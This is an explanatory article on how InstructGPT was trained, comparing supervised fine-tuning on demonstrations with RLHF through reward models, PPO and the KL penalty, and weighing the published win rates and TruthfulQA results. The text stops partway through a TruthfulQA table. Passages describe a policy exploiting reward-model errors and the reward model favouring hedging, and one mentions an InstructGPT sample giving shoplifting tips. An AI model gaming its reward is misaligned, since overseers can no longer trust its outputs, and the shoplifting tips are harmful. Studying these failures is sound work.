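# InstructGPT and supervised instruction tuning compared with reinforcement learning from human preferences

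## What are the three ways of training being compared?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages, books and code. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. The most important base model in this comparison is OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. It can continue almost any passage fluently, but pretraining favours likely text, and the text likely to follow a request is often not an answer to it.

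Two kinds of human data can close that gap. People can write answers for the model to copy, or they can read answers that a model has produced and pick the better one. Training the model towards the kind of answer that people pick is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer can use written answers alone, written answers followed by RLHF, or RLHF alone. OpenAI used written answers followed by RLHF for InstructGPT, a family of models built from GPT-3. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that these models had become the default on OpenAI's commercial interface. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes the InstructGPT recipe as the template for much of what followed. Because InstructGPT combined both kinds of data, its success does not by itself show how much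 each contributed, or whether either could have been enough alone.

### The Moon landing, for a six-year-old

OpenAI gave the example of a prompt that asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with a list of further requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues the prompt as if it were text on a random web page. A line like that could easily belong to a list of similar lines on a web page, so the output is a reasonable prediction, though it is useless to the person who asked.

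A demonstration is a person's answer to a prompt, written for the model to copy. In the Stanford lecture *Post-training*, Yang gives one for the same task, in which astronauts ride a giant rocket ship to the Moon, walk around exploring, and come home with moon rocks to show everyone.

A comparison is a person's judgment that one answer is better than another. Lambert presents two accurate answers to the Moon prompt. One mentions the Apollo program, the year 1969, and a spacecraft descending to the surface to collect samples. The other describes people building a special rocket and two astronauts who walk around and come home safely. A judge who keeps the child's age in mind would probably choose the second answer, and only that choice goes into the data. The judge doesn't give a reason or write a better answer, and need not be able to write one. Judges also disagree a good deal. *Training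 language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, found that the people who labelled its training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Training on human comparisons was used for games and simulated robots before it was applied to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare video clips one or two seconds long. They wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise good performance but not demonstrate it, such as moving a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used comparisons to train the language model GPT-2 to continue passages in a given style and to summarise text. In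 *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on demonstrations, which were human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and then trained it on preferences. Ouyang and colleagues later used the same sequence to train models on a broad range of written instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate demonstrations, requires little change to the training method. Developers continue next-token prediction, but on prompts paired with good answers, so that each token of those answers becomes more probable. Comparisons are harder to use because they provide a judgment but no text to imitate.

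The usual solution has two parts. The first is a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, called the reward. Its developers train it on the comparisons to give the higher reward to the answer people preferred. Christiano and colleagues compare these rewards to Elo ratings in chess. The gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other, and the gap between two rewards estimates the chance that a person picks one answer over the other. A high reward therefore means that people like these judges would probably choose the answer, which doesn't necessarily mean the answer is good.

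People don't judge every output directly because, as Yang explains, reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than they can supply. She says developers collect comparisons instead of marks out of ten because ratings are noisy, and the same summary might get 3.2 from one person and 6.6 from another. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also saw that people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores.

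The second part is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and the algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much any one update can change the model. Unlike SFT, which uses a fixed set of answers that someone else wrote, reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it has just produced. This is called on-policy learning.

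This process can go wrong if unrestrained, because the reward model only predicts human judgment and is most reliable on text similar to the text it was trained on. If some cheerful phrase happened to score well, the trained model could end up putting it in every answer. Developers therefore subtract a KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the one from which reinforcement learning began. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the outputs varied, since the model might otherwise settle on a single kind of answer, and to keep them close to the text the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the judges looked only at style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

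### The three routes, and what they are not

*Demonstrations only* means SFT on human-written answers, with no further training. *Demonstrations followed by RLHF* means the same SFT and then reinforcement learning against a reward model, as in InstructGPT. *Direct RL on preferences* means RLHF that starts from a model not trained on human demonstrations of the task.

Direct RL on preferences skips the demonstrations but keeps both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Despite the similar name, direct preference optimization (DPO) is a different method. It trains on the comparisons with a loss much like that of SFT, and uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. A model trained with DPO may or may not have been trained on demonstrations first.

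| Method | Human data | Training algorithm | Model at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Demonstrations | SFT | Base model |
| Demonstrations followed by RLHF | Demonstrations, then comparisons | SFT, then reinforcement learning | Base model for SFT; the SFT model for reinforcement learning |
| Direct RL on preferences | Comparisons | Reinforcement learning | Base model |
| DPO, for contrast | Comparisons | Supervised-style loss | Base model or SFT model |

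The columns of this table are easy to conflate. If a model trained with RLHF beats one trained with SFT, the cause could be the comparisons, the reinforcement learning, or both. Dropping the demonstrations also changes both the model that reinforcement learning starts from and the model that the KL penalty holds it near. On the InstructGPT route, the penalty holds the model near its demonstration-trained version, so the demonstrations keep shaping the result throughout reinforcement learning. In direct RL, the penalty holds the model near the base model.

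Few published systems are pure examples of one of the three methods. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models on demonstrations but chose which version to keep by its reward-model score, so the human comparisons also influenced the "demonstrations only" baseline. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books before reinforcement learning, so they did not start from the plain pretrained model, although the books were not demonstrations of the target style. OpenAI noted that it had trained the InstructGPT models customers used on the same human data as the models in the paper, but by a slightly different method. The term "base model" is also looser than it was in 2020, since, as Lambert remarks, base models are becoming more flexible through better data mixtures and an extra stage of "midtraining". Many current recipes also add reinforcement learning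 in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, with no human preference involved.

### Who wrote the answers

Instruction tuning is SFT on many instructions paired with answers, and the term covers three sorts of data that can teach rather different things.

Demonstrations for supervised training can be written for the purpose, as the InstructGPT labelers' were, or converted from existing data. FLAN and T0, two collections from 2021, add instructions in ordinary English to public datasets for language tasks. For example, a dataset of film reviews marked positive or negative becomes a set of requests to judge the tone of a review, each with a one-word answer. Conversion takes little effort and yields many examples. Ouyang and colleagues count 1.2 million in FLAN and 96 million in the version of T0 they used. But public datasets tend to cover tasks that a computer can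 mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, according to Ouyang and colleagues, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. If a model does poorly after training on FLAN, the cause may therefore be the limits of converted datasets rather than learning from demonstrations in general.

The answers can also come from another language model. Yang describes a 2022 method in which a model generates the instructions, inputs and outputs. Her example is Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. If the model that generated the answers was itself trained with RLHF, a second model that learns to copy them picks up some of the effect of human preferences, even though its developers used only SFT and collected no comparisons.

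### Helpful, truthful, honest

An answer is helpful if it follows the user's intention and helps with the task. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers that a helpful answer uses clear language, doesn't ramble, and answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. The main measure of helpfulness is the win rate, the share of pairs in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. This measure is indirect because the judges did not write the prompts and have to guess what the user wanted.

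A model's statements are truthful if they are true, and honest if they match what the model represents as true. A model that learned a common misconception from its training text can repeat it honestly and still be wrong. It could also, in principle, output a true statement that it represents as false. Testing honesty requires a way to determine what the model represents as true, and Ouyang and colleagues had none, so they measured truthfulness. In the conference version of the paper, they define an aligned model as "helpful, truthful, and harmless", where the earlier version has "honest" instead of "truthful".

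The two tests of truthfulness measure different things. TruthfulQA is a set of questions meant to draw out falsehoods that people commonly repeat. The other test counts closed-domain hallucinations, which are pieces of information in an answer that don't appear in the text it was supposed to rely on. If a summary adds a correct date that isn't in the article, the date counts as a hallucination, but a false claim accurately repeated from the article does not.

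Helpfulness and truthfulness can diverge just as easily. A model that replies "I have no comment" to every question is truthful but unhelpful, which is why results on TruthfulQA often count answers that are both truthful and informative. Ouyang and colleagues give an example of the opposite problem. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote a well-organised paragraph claiming that unnamed experts believe eating a sock helps the brain out of its meditative state, before conceding that no hard evidence supports this. A hurried judge might rate the reply's tone and structure highly.

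How much such an answer gains or loses also depends on the judges' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting training data. For the final evaluations they reversed that order for most tasks, though a much more helpful answer could still win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. A win rate from those evaluations therefore combines all three qualities, and the same two answers could rank differently under the training instructions.

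## How was InstructGPT trained?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts), starting each from a GPT-3 model of the same size. It first used SFT on demonstrations, then trained the reward model, then ran PPO. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* notes that a developer can keep repeating the last two steps with rankings of the newest model's answers. OpenAI did this only to a limited extent, and most of its rankings compared answers from supervised models.

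### The labelers and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. In a screening test, researchers checked how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. They also scored the candidate's own answers to sensitive prompts out of seven. The cut-offs were roughly 75% agreement and a score of six. The contractors were therefore selected partly for agreeing with OpenAI's researchers, who also wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of these labelers and researchers, not to "human values" in any broader sense.

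When labeling training data, the contractors put helpfulness first because ranking it lower would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, which the researchers left for later work. They expected the right level of refusal to differ between applications and worried that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocuous requests. In a sample from the paper that shows the effect of this choice, InstructGPT gives a paragraph of tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught.

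Labelers also had instructions to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this led the reward model to favor hedging. For example, InstructGPT's answer to a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed began with a claim that nobody could accurately predict the result. Researchers also gave feedback and rewrote confusing instructions during the project, so the training data does not reflect one fixed standard.

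### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI wanted to train on the kinds of instructions that customers would give, but customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so labelers wrote the first prompts themselves. For some prompts, they invented a task, aiming for variety. For others, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked positive or negative. They based others on the uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. A separate labeler first turned those descriptions into vague task outlines to protect the applicants' anonymity.

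OpenAI used this data to train the first InstructGPT model, with SFT alone, and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where a notice warned them that OpenAI might use their prompts to train later versions. Those prompts made up most of the data for the reward model and all of it for PPO. OpenAI did not use data from customers' live products. It took at most 200 prompts from any one user, dropped near-duplicates that shared a long opening, and filtered out training prompts that contained personal information. It divided the data by user, so that no one's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

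| Training set | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | One demonstration per prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers per prompt |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers wrote about 89% of the SFT prompts, while customers wrote 80% of the reward model's prompts and every PPO prompt. The prompts in OpenAI's main evaluation also came from customers. The RLHF stage therefore added both a new kind of feedback and far more of the kind of prompts used in that evaluation. Demonstrations for 30,000 customer prompts might have given SFT some of the same benefit, but Ouyang and colleagues do not report such a model.

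The SFT prompts, about 13,000 in all, were also less varied than their number suggests. When a labeler wrote an instruction with ten worked examples, OpenAI turned it into ten training examples, each asking for one of the answers and giving the other nine as context. Many of the demonstrations were very short, with a median length of 18 tokens for prompts that labelers wrote and 39 for prompts from customers. The supervised training data contained many one-word labels and comparatively few long, open-ended replies, although customers asked for open-ended writing more often than anything else.

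### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss, the same quantity that pretraining minimises. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, its standard form is

$$\text{loss}(\phi) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the model with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it assigns to the next token of the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model assigns it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

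OpenAI trained the SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. The loss on held-out validation demonstrations began to rise after the first epoch, which normally means that a model is memorising its training examples and that training should stop. Ouyang and colleagues continued because further epochs still improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. They chose the final version of each SFT model by its reward score on validation prompts, because this score predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

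These results can both hold because validation loss depends on the probability of one labeler's exact words, whereas reward scores and human ratings depend on the answers the model itself writes. A model can get worse at predicting a labeler's wording and still write answers that people like. OpenAI had trained the reward model on rankings of answers from earlier supervised models, so the steps overlapped more than the usual three-part diagram of InstructGPT suggests.

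### The reward model

For each prompt, a labeler saw between four and nine answers. The labeler gave each one an overall score from 1 to 7, answered some yes-or-no questions about it (for instance, whether it gave harmful advice) and then ranked the whole set. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because four ranked answers contain six pairs and nine contain 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before OpenAI discarded ties. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person label each comparison.

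The reward model is itself a language model, with the last layer, which normally produces next-token probabilities, replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each prompt, OpenAI trained it to minimise

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

In this formula, $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters. In each pair, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The sum runs over all the pairs in the labeler's ranking. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. $K$ is the number of answers in the ranking, so there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

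Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the other answer 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicted a 73% chance that the labeler would make this choice. The loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other answer, which the model gave a 27% chance, the loss would have been 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, whether or not the two scores are already in the right order.

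The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would produce the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore shifted all the rewards by a constant so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average. A positive reward then means roughly that an answer scored higher than a typical demonstration. The comparison is only rough because labelers never compared answers to different prompts, and the loss does not put those answers on a common scale.

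Ouyang and colleagues had trouble with overfitting here as well. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfit in a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in several pairs and the model updated on the same text repeatedly. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. This also took much less computation, because the model had to process each of nine answers only once instead of running separately for 36 pairs. They still trained for only one epoch, since validation loss got visibly worse after that.

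All three sizes of InstructGPT learned from a 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter version might have predicted preferences better, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed much more compute. The paper's main text describes the reward model as starting from an SFT model, but according to the appendix, the final version started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets such as BoolQ and DROP, "mostly for historical reasons", and the choice of starting point made little difference.

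To test how well such a model predicts people's choices, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model predicted the left-out labelers' choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose data was used in training. Two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeler's choice almost as well as another labeler would. It was still wrong on nearly three comparisons in ten, and it is the only source of information about people's preferences during PPO.

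### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In each training episode, the model answered one customer prompt and received a score without a human judging the answer. OpenAI ran about 256,000 episodes in roughly 500 batches of 512, so the model answered each of its 31,000 prompts about eight times.

Some prompts are easier than others, so PPO compares each answer's score with the reward expected for that prompt. A second model, called the value function, estimates this expected reward. OpenAI started it as a copy of the reward model. PPO makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer scores better than the estimate and less probable if it scores worse. It also clips these changes, so with OpenAI's setting of 0.2, there is no further benefit in that round from moving a token's probability more than 20% from its value when the model wrote the answer.

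The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

$\pi_\phi^{RL}$ is the model being trained, and $\pi^{SFT}$ is the supervised model that PPO started from, which stays fixed. $E$ denotes an average. The first brackets contain the reward $r_\theta(x,y)$ minus the KL penalty, averaged over customer prompts and the current model's answers to them.

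The penalty compares how probable the answer is under each of the two models. Suppose a 100-token answer earns a reward of 1.5, and each token is on average about 10.5% more probable under the trained model than under the fixed one. The logarithm of the ratio between the answer's two probabilities is then about 10. OpenAI's default value of $\beta$ was 0.02, so the penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the net reward is 1.3. If each token were about 65% more probable, the logarithm would be about 50 and the penalty 1, leaving a net reward of only 0.5. The trained model can still move far from the fixed one, but only for answers whose reward outweighs the penalty. If $\gamma$ is zero, the ideal result is the fixed model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward answers, which PPO can only approximate.

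Ouyang and colleagues tested several values of $\beta$ and found the best human ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02. Ratings were poor at 0, where no penalty keeps the model from exploiting the reward model's errors, and at 2, where the penalty presumably outweighs most improvements in reward.

The remaining term, with coefficient $\gamma$, rewards the model for giving high probability to ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. It continues next-token prediction during reinforcement learning and does not depend on human preferences. In plain PPO, $\gamma$ is zero. PPO-ptx, the version that the paper calls InstructGPT, uses 27.8. This value is not directly comparable with 0.02 because the two coefficients multiply quantities on different scales.

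### Benchmark losses and PPO-ptx

OpenAI added the pretraining term because plain PPO made the models worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a decline an "alignment tax", and worry that it gives developers a reason to prefer models without alignment training. The table gives their results for the largest models on three tests. SQuADv2 consists of answerable and unanswerable questions about passages, DROP consists of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage, and the third test is translation from French into English. Higher scores are better. "With examples" means that the prompt contained several solved examples of the task.

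| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

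Plain PPO scored far below GPT-3 on every row, and the pretraining term recovered much of the loss on most of them. The exception was DROP without examples, where PPO-ptx did no better than SFT. The SFT model had already lost almost 12 points there before any reinforcement learning, so some of the tax came from training on the demonstrations.

Part of the decline in scores may come from answer format rather than lost ability. SQuADv2 and DROP scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches a short reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44" and a model replies with a full sentence containing that range, the extra words lower its score. Solved examples show a model the expected format, which would explain why SFT no longer scores below GPT-3 on DROP once the prompt includes them. But plain PPO scored well below GPT-3 even with examples, so format probably doesn't explain the whole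 decline.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, raising the KL penalty to hold the model closer to where it began. They tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, without the pretraining term and with GPT-3 as the reference. Even at $\beta = 2$, a hundred times the default, scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Using the supervised starting model as the reference gave similar results.

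This may be because the KL penalty applies only to the model's answers to customer prompts, which seldom resembled DROP questions. A model could stay close to GPT-3 on those prompts and still change on others, since the same parameters produce all its outputs. The pretraining term acts directly on a much broader range of text. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, setting $\gamma$ to 20 or more reversed the declines on SQuAD and DROP, reduced reward modestly, and had no clear effect on human ratings.

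PPO-ptx had its own drawbacks. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every training episode, which doubled the training time. The benefit also faded somewhat when the researchers trained the small model for twice as many episodes, with its scores on both tests falling from above GPT-3's to slightly below. The researchers also point out that pretraining text contains undesirable material, so continuing to train on it may make some bad behaviour more likely.

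### The model from which PPO started

Ouyang and colleagues started PPO from a separate supervised model, not from the SFT baseline. They trained this model on the demonstrations for two epochs instead of 16 and mixed in 10% pretraining text, because they found that the mixture helped PPO. The same model was the fixed reference in the KL penalty, although the formula and the main text simply call it SFT.

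The difference in test scores between the SFT baseline and the PPO models therefore doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning improved a single model. More epochs of training on demonstrations had improved human ratings, so the two-epoch model that PPO started from was probably worse than the baseline. If so, PPO improved its starting model by more than the comparison shows. OpenAI also chose the SFT baselines by reward score but the final PPO models by human ratings, which may have given the PPO models an advantage on a test that also used human ratings.

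The researchers also tried other starting models for PPO, trained for one or two epochs on the demonstrations with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text mixed in. Only the 10% mixture stood out, and otherwise the choice seemed to matter little. Because all of these models had been trained on the demonstrations, the experiment does not show whether PPO could have started from GPT-3 itself.

### Compute

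A petaflop/s-day is the work done by a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 for the SFT model of that size and 60 for PPO-ptx, about 0.1% and 1.6% of the pretraining figure. Reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much compute as SFT because it has to generate new answers throughout training and run the reward model, the value function and the fixed reference model alongside the model being trained. PPO-ptx also trains on pretraining text.

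These figures leave out the labelers. The researchers say that data collection and computing, including failed and experimental runs, together cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3. But they acknowledge in the checklist attached to the conference version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they don't give the labelers' hourly wage or total pay. They also don't break down the labelers' time by task, so the paper doesn't show whether 13,000 demonstrations cost more or less than 33,000 rankings.

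## What did reinforcement learning add in InstructGPT's own tests?

Labelers preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from GPT-3 about 85% of the time. This figure reflects the combined effect of demonstrations and RLHF, because GPT-3 was trained with neither. Comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model isolates the effect of RLHF. OpenAI also made that comparison, but it published fewer numbers for it, and some of them conflict.

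### How OpenAI ran the test

For the main test, OpenAI used prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Labelers compared the models' answers, and Ouyang and colleagues calculated how often each model's answer beat the one from the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They chose that model as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. A win rate above 50% means that labelers preferred a model's answers to the SFT model's more often than not.

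Labelers also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and marked yes or no whether it attempted the right task, respected explicit limits such as a maximum number of paragraphs, invented information, or used language unsuitable for a customer assistant. They checked for sexual content, violent content and harmful advice too, but these were too rare to show a statistical difference between the models.

Ouyang and colleagues thought the test prompts might put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for an instruction-following model. They repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got much the same results, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes. This concern hardly applies to the SFT model. The customers who wrote the original prompts were using an early InstructGPT that OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations, so if the prompts favored any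 kind of model, they favored one like the SFT model.

A bigger concern was that the judges had also written the demonstrations and ranked the answers in the training data. OpenAI therefore hired a separate group who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test. According to Ouyang and colleagues, these labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original group. They ranked the models much as the original group did and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the tastes of the 40 or so people who trained it. But OpenAI recruited both groups through the same two companies, so the result is weaker evidence about people in general.

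### How often did judges prefer InstructGPT to the SFT model?

The PPO models did best, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, and plain GPT-3. To find the prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and they used the text that scored highest with the reward model. GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time with that text in front of each instruction, compared with 85% without it.

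Plain PPO and PPO-ptx got similar preference results, so the improvement over SFT did not depend on the extra pretraining text used in PPO-ptx. OpenAI's announcement also describes InstructGPT's quality ratings as much higher than those of the SFT models. Reinforcement learning therefore clearly improved on SFT in these tests, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The March 2022 version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a win rate against "our baseline" of 73.4% for InstructGPT, 29.8% for a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on FLAN and 26.8% for one fine-tuned on T0. FLAN and T0 are the two collections of converted public datasets. The baseline elsewhere in the paper is the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, so the 73.4% seems to mean that judges preferred InstructGPT to that model nearly three times in four, which is hard to reconcile with the other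 results.

One difficulty is InstructGPT's 71% win rate over GPT-3 with the special prompt. Judges liked the SFT model's answers significantly more than that version of GPT-3's, so InstructGPT should have beaten the SFT model less than 71% of the time, not more. The margin of error on the 71% is plus or minus four points, which could hide a small difference between the two opponents but probably not a large one.

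The FLAN and T0 results allow a more exact check. Judges preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of direct comparisons, again give or take four points. The reward model's training assumes that preferences behave like Elo ratings. On that assumption, InstructGPT's odds of beating FLAN equal its odds of beating the SFT model multiplied by the SFT model's odds of beating FLAN. If FLAN won 29.8% of its comparisons with the SFT model, the odds in favour of the SFT model were about 2.4 to 1. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the SFT model gives odds of about 2.8 to 1. Multiplying the unrounded odds gives InstructGPT about 6.5 to 1 over FLAN, or a win rate of 87%, well above the 78% observed in the direct comparison.

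InstructGPT's 78% win rate against FLAN gives a different estimate of its win rate against the SFT model. The 78% is equivalent to odds of about 3.5 to 1. Dividing by the SFT model's odds over FLAN, 2.4 to 1, gives InstructGPT odds of roughly 1.5 to 1 over the SFT model, or a win rate of 60%. The same calculation with T0, which lost to InstructGPT 79% of the time, gives 58%. Given the margins of error on the two direct comparisons, these estimates could range from about 52% to 66%.

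A win rate of around 60% fits the published chart and the other evidence better than 73.4% does, but the chart does not settle the matter. In the conference version, the highest labelled mark on the chart's axis is 0.6, so a model at 0.734 would be well above it. Ouyang and colleagues also left the 73.4%, 29.8% and 26.8% figures out of that version without explaining why, but kept the 85% and 71%. The 73.4% may refer to a different baseline or a different version of a model, and people's choices may not combine as neatly as Elo ratings do.

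The difference affects the estimate of how much each stage of training contributed. A win rate of 85% over GPT-3 means odds of 5.7 to 1. If InstructGPT beat the SFT model 60% of the time, the SFT model should have beaten GPT-3 about 79% of the time, and most of the improvement came from demonstrations. If InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4% of the time, the SFT model should have beaten GPT-3 only about 67% of the time, and slightly more than half of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

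In an interview with Scale AI, Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, called supervised learning a tool that the team still used but "not the main one". Scale AI itself credits RLHF with a considerably larger improvement than supervised fine-tuning. The company supplied some of the labelers, so it had a commercial interest in the value of human feedback. Its ranking is correct for the finished models, since InstructGPT beat the SFT model. But InstructGPT was also trained on demonstrations, so the ranking may well be wrong about how much each stage contributed.

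### How much did the supervised data matter?

The FLAN and T0 models show how much a supervised baseline depends on its data. OpenAI fine-tuned each from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples, whereas the SFT model had about 13,000. Judges still preferred the SFT model to FLAN about 70% of the time and to T0 about 73%, if the published win rates are right. Ouyang and colleagues describe FLAN and T0 as only "slightly worse" than the SFT model, which seems inconsistent with these win rates.

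More training on the same collection would probably not have helped. The FLAN model's reward score stopped improving after about 400,000 examples, and OpenAI used a version trained on 896,000. Both models beat plain GPT-3 but only roughly matched GPT-3 with the special prompt. The researchers attribute these results to the narrow range of tasks in public datasets and the limited variety of their inputs.

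Using FLAN to represent instruction tuning in general would therefore overstate what reinforcement learning added, because InstructGPT's 78% win rate over FLAN reflects both PPO and demonstrations closer to what customers wanted. If the 60% estimate is right, the gap between FLAN and SFT was larger than the gap between SFT and InstructGPT.

### What TruthfulQA measures

Helpfulness ratings are a poor measure of truthfulness, so OpenAI also used a separate test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Some people would answer these questions wrongly because of a common misconception, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model Lin and colleagues tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

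GPT-3 was also at a disadvantage on this test. Evans, Lin and Hilton explain in a 2022 comparison of newer models that they had used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to help filter the questions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also scored their models on the questions that had not been filtered this way. On those questions, the PPO models' lead over GPT-3 was a couple of percentage points smaller but still significant.

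OpenAI used the version of TruthfulQA in which the model writes a short answer. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) warned in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that a flaw in the multiple-choice version could inflate scores, but that flaw does not affect the results here.

Each written answer gets separate marks for truth and informativeness. Any falsehood makes the whole answer false, while a reply such as "I don't know" counts as true but uninformative. The share of answers that are both true and informative is therefore the more useful figure.

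People can mark the answers, but Lin and colleagues also built an automatic judge to make the test cheaper. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on human ratings to predict how a person would mark a new answer. In their experiments, the judge's predictions matched human ratings of truth about 90% of the time, even for families of models whose answers were not in its training data.

### The automatic scores

OpenAI ran the test with several prompts. The basic prompt gave six example questions with answers before the real question. A longer prompt added instructions to answer literally, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The table shows the automatic judge's results for the 175-billion-parameter models, as percentages of all answers.

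| Prompt and measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, true | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Basic prompt, true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
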